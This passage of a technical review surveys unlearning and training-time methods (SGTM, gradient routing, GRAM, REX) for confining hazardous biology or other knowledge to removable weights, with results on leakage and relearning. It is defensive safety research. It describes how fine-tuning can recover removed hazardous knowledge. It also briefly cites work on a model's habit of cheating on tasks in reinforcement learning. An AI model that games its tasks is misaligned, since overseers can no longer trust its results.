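They tested AlphaEdit and two other existing methods. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change, and SimNPO trains the model against the answers it is meant to forget, without choosing a location. A fourth method, the oracle, used gradient difference but could change only the weights in the forget groups' masks. The table shows results for email addresses. The first two columns give the percentage of tokens the model still predicted correctly in addresses it was meant to forget, and the next two give the change in MMLU accuracy in percentage points.

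| Method | Tokens recalled, 1B | Tokens recalled, 7B | MMLU change, 1B | MMLU change, 7B | AUC, 1B | AUC, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 37.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 1.6 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 9.8 | −1.8 | −28.8 | 0.515 | 0.512 |
| Oracle | 1.6 | 1.6 | −1.2 | −1.5 | 0.915 | 0.911 |

The existing methods scored at or barely above chance, even when they suppressed the answers well. In the larger model, MemFlex left as few correct tokens as the oracle did, but its AUC was 0.500. The oracle changed no weights outside the masks, so its AUC was presumably below 1 because it left some of the planted weights unchanged.

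The test is especially hard for methods that choose whole layers or modules. The planted weights were scattered evenly, so every large module contained about the same proportion of them, and no choice of module could do much better than chance. Boglioni and colleagues found that AlphaEdit and MemFlex were no more precise within the modules they had chosen. Still, an AUC of 0.5 here doesn't mean these methods would be equally imprecise in a model where related facts tend to be stored in the same layers.

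### Which facts leaked

Boglioni and colleagues then trained the unlearned models further on questions about other people and counted how many of 100 forgotten people had their details leak at least once in 200 attempts. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked email addresses for a large part of the forget set, SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest. This fits the idea that changing the planted weights can remove the fact itself, while changing other weights may only cancel its effect, as adding −5 cancels +5.

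The results for phone numbers and driver's license numbers fit less well. SimNPO resisted this test as well as the oracle did for both, although its AUC was only about 0.515. For license numbers, the two methods leaked the same people's details, which suggests that some facts are harder to remove whichever weights a method targets. MemFlex also leaked no phone numbers in the larger model, despite an AUC of 0.500. A method therefore does not need high precision to pass this test. The test may also be too weak to reveal everything that survived, especially in the larger model. That model leaked less overall, but Boglioni and colleagues could not tell whether this was because removal worked better or because their test was limited.

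The oracle's success suggests that existing unlearning methods fail partly because they can't find the right weights. Its objective was simpler than SimNPO's, yet it made the larger model forget more of the email addresses and lowered its MMLU score by 1.5 points instead of 28.8. But the oracle also differed from SimNPO in its objective and the number of weights it could change. Applying gradient difference to an equally large random set of weights would separate the benefit of the true location from the benefit of changing fewer weights. Lee and colleagues included that kind of control and found no clear benefit from the true location, but they measured suppression rather than leakage. Running both tests on the same models would show whether the true location matters mainly for durability.

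### Knowledge that ordinary training placed freely

There are reasons to doubt that results from planted facts carry over to ordinary models, where nobody assigned the knowledge to particular weights. Deeb and Roger found that two methods that seemed to remove fine-tuned facts mostly hid facts learned in pretraining. Lee and colleagues also caution that their controlled result may not apply to models trained with all weights free. In their first experiment, which used such models, random vectors still beat the located ones. But because the true location was unknown, that experiment can't show what perfect localization would achieve.

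Where a network stores a fact can matter after training, even if the location was arbitrary beforehand. The facts in LACUNA could have gone into many different sets of weights, but once the models had learned them, changing the weights that held them gave better results than existing methods. The same is probably true of facts learned in ordinary training, though their locations may be less distinct. Guo and colleagues studied facts from pretraining, and their results suggest that targeting the right stage of recall can help even when the exact weights are unknown.

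LACUNA's masks also separated the knowledge to be forgotten from the knowledge to be kept, which ordinary training doesn't do. In CLUE's analysis of the biosecurity questions in WMDP, only 4% of the model's parts (which Chen and colleagues call neurons) mattered for the hazardous answers and not for sentiment classification, while 44% mattered for both. Large circuits will overlap somewhat by chance, so these figures may exaggerate how much knowledge the two tasks share. But if hazardous biology shares this many weights with sentiment classification, it probably shares more with ordinary biology, and even an unlearning method given every relevant weight would have to damage some useful knowledge.

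Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge may not be very localized in ordinary models. When data is known in advance to be sensitive, they suggest confining what the model learns from it to chosen weights during training, as methods such as SGTM and REX are meant to do with hazardous knowledge.

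## Confining hazardous knowledge to chosen weights during training

Developers can use gradient masking to decide before training which weights will hold hazardous knowledge, so they don't have to search for it afterwards. Deleting those weights should remove the knowledge.

The obvious alternative is data filtering, which keeps hazardous text out of the training data. A model can't store text it wasn't trained on, so researchers treat a perfectly filtered model as the standard to match. But real filters make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology text. More than half of what it flagged was harmless, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. A looser filter would discard less but miss more. The main argument for masking is that missed text may undermine it less than it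 undermines filtering.

### Gradient routing and absorption

Cloud and colleagues call the general method gradient routing. Backpropagation computes gradients from the output backward. If g(u) is the gradient at unit u, the gradient at an earlier unit v is

g(v) = Σ α(v,u)·g(u)·∂u/∂v

where the sum covers every unit u that receives v's output directly. The α values, all 1 in ordinary training, form the mask and can differ for each token as well as each example. Setting an α to 0 stops that example from changing anything further back along that connection.

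In one test, researchers trained a 303-million-parameter transformer on web text. Wherever the next token was "California", they let gradients through only one entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the output tokens most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had never masked gradients for those tokens. They call this effect absorption, meaning that masking gradients on a narrow set of examples also localizes related knowledge from unmasked examples.

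Their proposed explanation is that routing creates units in the chosen region that are useful for more than the labeled examples. These units also help process related unlabeled text and reduce the network's errors there. With less error left to correct, the rest of the network learns less of the same material.

A network with two weights shows how this could work. Suppose its answer to a hazardous question is r + f, where f is a reserved weight and r is a general one. Both start at 0, and the right answer is 1. A labeled example changes only f, while an unlabeled one changes both, in proportion to the remaining error. If a random half of the examples have labels, f changes on every example and r on only half of them, so training ends with f near 2/3 and r near 1/3, and deleting f leaves an answer near 1/3. If a filter removes the labeled half instead, r learns from the other half alone and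 eventually reaches 1. With 90% of the examples labeled, r ends near 0.09 under routing but still eventually reaches 1 under filtering.

The reserved weights can absorb knowledge from unlabeled text only if they are active on that text. DEMix, an older design that gives each kind of text its own feed-forward module, leaves them inactive. Cloud and colleagues found that deleting DEMix's module for unwanted text removed the knowledge only when every unwanted example had a label.

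The researchers compared routing with filtering in a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They tried to remove what the model learned from stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, which made up a fifth of the total. Whenever some of those stories lacked labels, routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering, even after they retrained the model on 64 of the forgotten stories. When all of those stories were labeled, the filtered model relearned the least from retraining. Routing also made the model worse at all other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

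In a larger test, the researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 feed-forward units in each of the first eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. To repair the damage, they trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary text, then retrained it for up to 20 steps on two biology documents. The remaining increases were 0.18 on biology and 0.03 on ordinary text. The biology figure hardly changed when they excluded the 20 routed tokens from the calculation, which suggests that the units had absorbed more than those words.

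### SGTM

Shilov and colleagues introduced Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a stricter version of gradient routing. The earlier method, from Cloud and colleagues, blocks gradients at the outputs of chosen units. This distorts the gradients of earlier layers, and it doesn't protect the weight matrix that comes after those units, because that matrix's gradient doesn't pass through them. SGTM computes every gradient normally, then zeroes those of the weights that should stay unchanged.

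It reserves a few attention heads and feed-forward units in every block and treats three classes of text differently.

| Text | Computing the output | Computing the update | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled as hazardous | Normal | Gradients of general weights set to zero | Reserved only |
| Labeled as harmless | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | General only |
| Unlabeled | Normal | Normal | All |

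The model learns to work without the reserved weights because of the rule for harmless text. After training, the developer permanently sets those weights to zero.

The main test used biology as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier had categorized 3.7% of the text as biology. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each of 16 blocks for biology. These made up about 4 million weights, or 1.7% of the model. They marked a random 10% of the other text as harmless and left the rest unlabeled. They added no artificial labeling errors, but articles on other subjects contain some biology.

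### SGTM and data filtering compared

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, they worked out how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on each kind of text. The table shows the percentage by which this falls short of the computation actually used. A high percentage is good for biology and bad for everything else.

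| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95 | 96 | 99 |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7 | 67 | 38 |
| General knowledge | −10 | −15 | 5 |

The weak filter's figure of 95 means its model predicted biology articles only as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% of the computation. The filters have some negative figures because more text on general subjects replaced the removed articles. The paper gives SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 5% in one place and 6% in another.

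SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of neighboring subjects than the strict filter did. It also had a higher biology loss than either filter at any given level of general performance, but that comparison sets the finished SGTM model against filtered models partway through training. With a fixed budget, a developer would get better general performance from either filter and remove nearly as much biology knowledge.

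Even before the reserved weights were deleted, the SGTM model had a shortfall of 85% on biology, meaning it had learned the subject only as well as an ordinary model would with 15% of the computation. Much of the effect therefore came from preventing learning rather than from deletion. There were probably too few reserved weights, as in LACUNA's smallest masks. A looser version reserved 256 units per block and let biology text also update the embeddings and the output matrices of the feed-forward layers. Its shortfall on biology was 30% before deletion and 88% after. This version would be much more useful to a developer who wanted to offer the full model to vetted biologists, but it removed less biology than the weak filter did.

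Relearning tests give stronger evidence that the removal was real. Shilov and colleagues trained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on all the data. This took 50 steps for a model unlearned with RMU, 325 for the weakly filtered model, and 350 for the SGTM and strictly filtered models. At 260,000 biology tokens per step, SGTM needed about 92 million, or two thirds of the biology text in the original training set. That looks more like learning the subject again than recovering hidden knowledge.

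A generally weaker model might also relearn more slowly, so the researchers stopped training the filtered models early, when they matched SGTM on general knowledge, and repeated the test. SGTM still took about as long to relearn as the model trained with the weak filter, but its biology loss fell faster at the start. Apparently some of the biology was easy to recover, though most was not.

### How much unlabeled text leaks

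The advantage over filtering should be clearest when labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues tested this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled, so it could update every weight. After they deleted the weights set aside for Spanish, the 64-million-parameter model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories plus 965,000 Spanish tokens.

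The paper defines leakage as the ratio of these two numbers, here 0.7%. For filtering it is always 100%, because every token the filter misses trains the whole model. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled. It was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters.

These figures may be too low. Deleting weights can make a model assign extremely small probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if some of the knowledge remains. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by fitting one adjustment per token, but they did not apply the correction when measuring leakage. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English, since the two share relatively few words.

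The same models provided a more direct test of absorption. With all masking turned off, Spanish stories produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English stories did, relative to the size of the weights, as absorption predicts. But in the general weights, the two languages produced gradients of similar size, so gradient size alone can't explain why so little knowledge of Spanish leaked into them. The researchers suggest that the direction of the gradients matters too.

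Shilov and colleagues also varied how often the classifier mislabeled English stories as Spanish. When the classifier missed some of the Spanish, SGTM removed more Spanish knowledge than filtering did at most of these error rates, but it usually did worse on English. When the classifier missed 1% of the Spanish, SGTM's final English loss was about the same as the filtered model's after 80% of its training.

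### Several removable domains in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several domains at once. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds one small feed-forward module per domain to every layer. Text from a domain activates and updates that domain's module. It also updates the shared weights, but only in a chosen fraction of batches (half in the main experiment). Some batches of general text also activate a randomly chosen module, so the shared weights learn to work with or without it. The developer can later keep or delete each module separately.

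In the main experiment, the researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. With different modules deleted, this one model performed about as well as five models trained on separately filtered data, and it took a fifth of the compute to train. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and both methods removed more knowledge in larger models. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above.

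Roland and colleagues also got this result without gradient routing. They trained a model on filtered text, froze it, and trained a separate LoRA adapter on each domain. With accurate labels, this did about as well as GRAM. GRAM did better when several domains had to be available at once, because combining adapters generally lowered performance while combining GRAM's modules did not.

GRAM also did better when labels were missing. The researchers removed the labels from half the training data and measured performance on the deleted domains as the share of ordinary training needed to reach the same loss. GRAM scored 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Part of the 0.60 reflects general skill with language. In a simpler experiment on stories, a model scored 0.65 on a topic that had been filtered out of its training data. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage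 to absorption, but say this explanation still needs direct investigation.

The relearning test was mild, using about half a million tokens from each deleted domain. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while the same test mostly reversed a standard unlearning method. An attacker with more data would recover more from any of these models, including the filtered ones.

### Does entanglement make unlearning harder?

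SGTM has also helped test an old assumption about unlearning. Many researchers believe that removing knowledge does more damage when it is entangled with the knowledge to be kept, meaning that the two share structure inside the network. Earlier studies compared different forget sets or algorithms, so something other than entanglement in the model could have caused the differences they found.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, changed the model instead. They trained six models on the same Wikipedia text and with the same design as in the SGTM experiment, using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps and ordinary training before that. They put SGTM last because absorption would have separated the subjects substantially if even a small share of SGTM steps had been spread throughout training.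 They didn't delete the reserved weights.

To check that this worked, they took 1,024 passages from each subject area, averaged each passage's final-layer vectors into one point, and measured how far apart the subjects' groups of points were. By all three measures, biology moved further from the other subjects as the share of SGTM steps rose. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fell into two groups of three.

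They then applied RMU and two other unlearning methods, WGA and WDR, to every model. WGA raises the loss on biology text while lowering it on other text, concentrating on biology tokens that the model predicts confidently. WDR trains on the other text while pushing all the weights away from their starting values.

The researchers compared the damage to unrelated subjects when biology loss had risen by 0.4. With WGA and RMU, the most disentangled models took about a quarter as much damage as the ordinary model. With WDR they took about three quarters as much, and the error ranges overlapped. RMU did little damage to any of the models, and the model with 20% SGTM was an exception to the pattern, doing as well as the disentangled group. On neighboring subjects such as medicine, WGA again did about four times as much damage to the ordinary model as to the most disentangled ones, while with RMU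 the models fell in no clear order.

The text and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, and the researchers set how much SGTM each one received, which supports a causal reading. SGTM must therefore have reduced the damage by changing something in the model, unless the reduction came from chance differences between training runs, which can't be ruled out with only one model at each level of SGTM. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that entanglement may not be the only cause, because changing the training may have altered other properties.

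One possible explanation is location, since SGTM both separates biology from other subjects and concentrates it in the reserved weights. Lee and colleagues' controlled experiment makes this less likely, because unlearning at the true location had no clear advantage. Another is how well each model knew biology to begin with. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the model trained entirely with SGTM had learned the subject poorly even before deletion. Wybitul and colleagues measured changes from each model's own starting loss, but raising an already high loss by 0.4 may be easier than raising a low one by the same amount.

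### Moving knowledge in a model that is already trained

SGTM and GRAM require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to achieve a similar separation in finished models. Their method, REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), works on mixture-of-experts models, which divide each feed-forward layer into many parallel parts called experts. A small trained component, the router, chooses a few experts for each token. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models tested, it chooses 8 of 256. REX has four stages:

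1. **Copy.** In each layer, the researchers find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most, compared with ordinary text, and add a copy of each. They also weaken the originals, by half in Qwen3.5's biology test.
2. **Separate.** They train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can update only the new experts, and ordinary text only the old ones, with the new experts switched off. Both kinds update the router, and extra loss terms push it to send hazardous text to the new experts and other text elsewhere.
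3. **Remove and clean.** They take out the new experts and apply a light version of RMU to what remains.
4. **Fine-tune and remove again.** They put the new experts back, fine-tune the whole model as a developer normally would, and take them out before release.

In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including Qwen3.5 with biology, the new experts had a learning rate of zero in the second stage. They were frozen copies of the original experts with a little added noise, so they could contain only what the originals already had. In these cases, training changed the router and the original experts; it did not move knowledge into the new experts, although the word "relocating" suggests that it did.

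On WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, Qwen3.5 originally scored 83.2%. Removing the new experts after the second stage reduced this to 62.9%, which left about two thirds of the model's lead over guessing. RMU then lowered the score to 32.4%. Over the whole process, the MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with most of the loss in biology and health subjects.

In Intern-S2, another of the models, the drop in WMDP score depended on which experts were removed, not just how many. Removing the new experts lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9% on average.

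Jin and colleagues also report that putting the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, and they conclude that the knowledge is stored in those experts. This probably overstates how much they hold, since the same experts made a difference of only 19 points before the cleanup. RMU scrambles hazardous text as it passes through the original experts. The new experts let the text bypass that damage, so knowledge that survived elsewhere could become usable again.

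The next table shows WMDP biology scores, in percent, before and after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instruction data. The researchers had removed the life-science parts of this data, so the fine-tuning was not an attempt to restore the knowledge.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 → 84.0 | 83.4 → 84.5 | 78.9 → 78.8 |
| REX's RMU step alone | 41.6 → 78.8 | 33.3 → 81.0 | 48.5 → 71.5 |
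| REX, fine-tuned without the new experts | 32.4 → 63.0 | 29.6 → 64.6 | 33.6 → 55.7 |
| REX, new experts put back for fine-tuning | 32.4 → 42.8 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 33.6 → 41.3 |

A separately tuned version of RMU, the best of nine existing methods on Qwen3.5, rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. REX's removal lasted much better, and much of the benefit came from keeping the new experts in place during fine-tuning. According to Jin and colleagues, the router sends related text to these experts, so they receive most of the updates, which are deleted when the developer removes the experts.

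Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts, so the third row is a better guide to what an outsider's fine-tuning would do. In that row, Qwen3.5 regained about 31 points from data without any life-science material. REX protects a model well during the developer's own later training, but much less well after release.

### Labels, prompts and shared knowledge

Except for REX, these methods require the developer to recognize a hazard before training. Absorption can make up for missing labels only if some of the relevant text is labeled. According to Cloud and colleagues, the results are also sensitive to which data the developer routes and where, and choosing data that will localize a broad capability is still an open problem.

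Most of the tests used small models or harmless stand-ins. The SGTM models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues measured only their loss in predicting text. GRAM's results are also losses. Gradient routing seems to work in larger models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to models of 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning. But the target was a habit of cheating on tasks, which may be easier to isolate than a body of knowledge.

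Even if training removed hazardous knowledge from the weights completely, a user could still supply the missing information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect both SGTM and data filtering to have this weakness, and they recommend SGTM only as one of several layers of protection. The pruning experiments with language models suggest that the weakness is serious, since those models could still use facts from a prompt after losing many of the facts they had learned in training.

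Hazardous and useful knowledge also overlap, whichever weights store them. SGTM's 38% shortfall in medicine, chemistry and environment comes partly from removing biology that those subjects use. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing can isolate a narrower set of dangerous skills than a filter can, which would improve the trade-off but not eliminate it.

Confining knowledge to chosen weights is poor evidence about where ordinary training would store it. Shilov and colleagues reserved the same small number of heads and units in every block without first checking where biology knowledge would naturally be stored, and Roland and colleagues got equivalent results from different arrangements of their modules. REX comes closer to testing natural storage, because it starts from the experts that hazardous text already uses most. In Qwen3.5, most of the hazardous knowledge remained after the copies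 of those experts were removed. It could have been in the weakened originals, the other experts or the attention layers, and the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.
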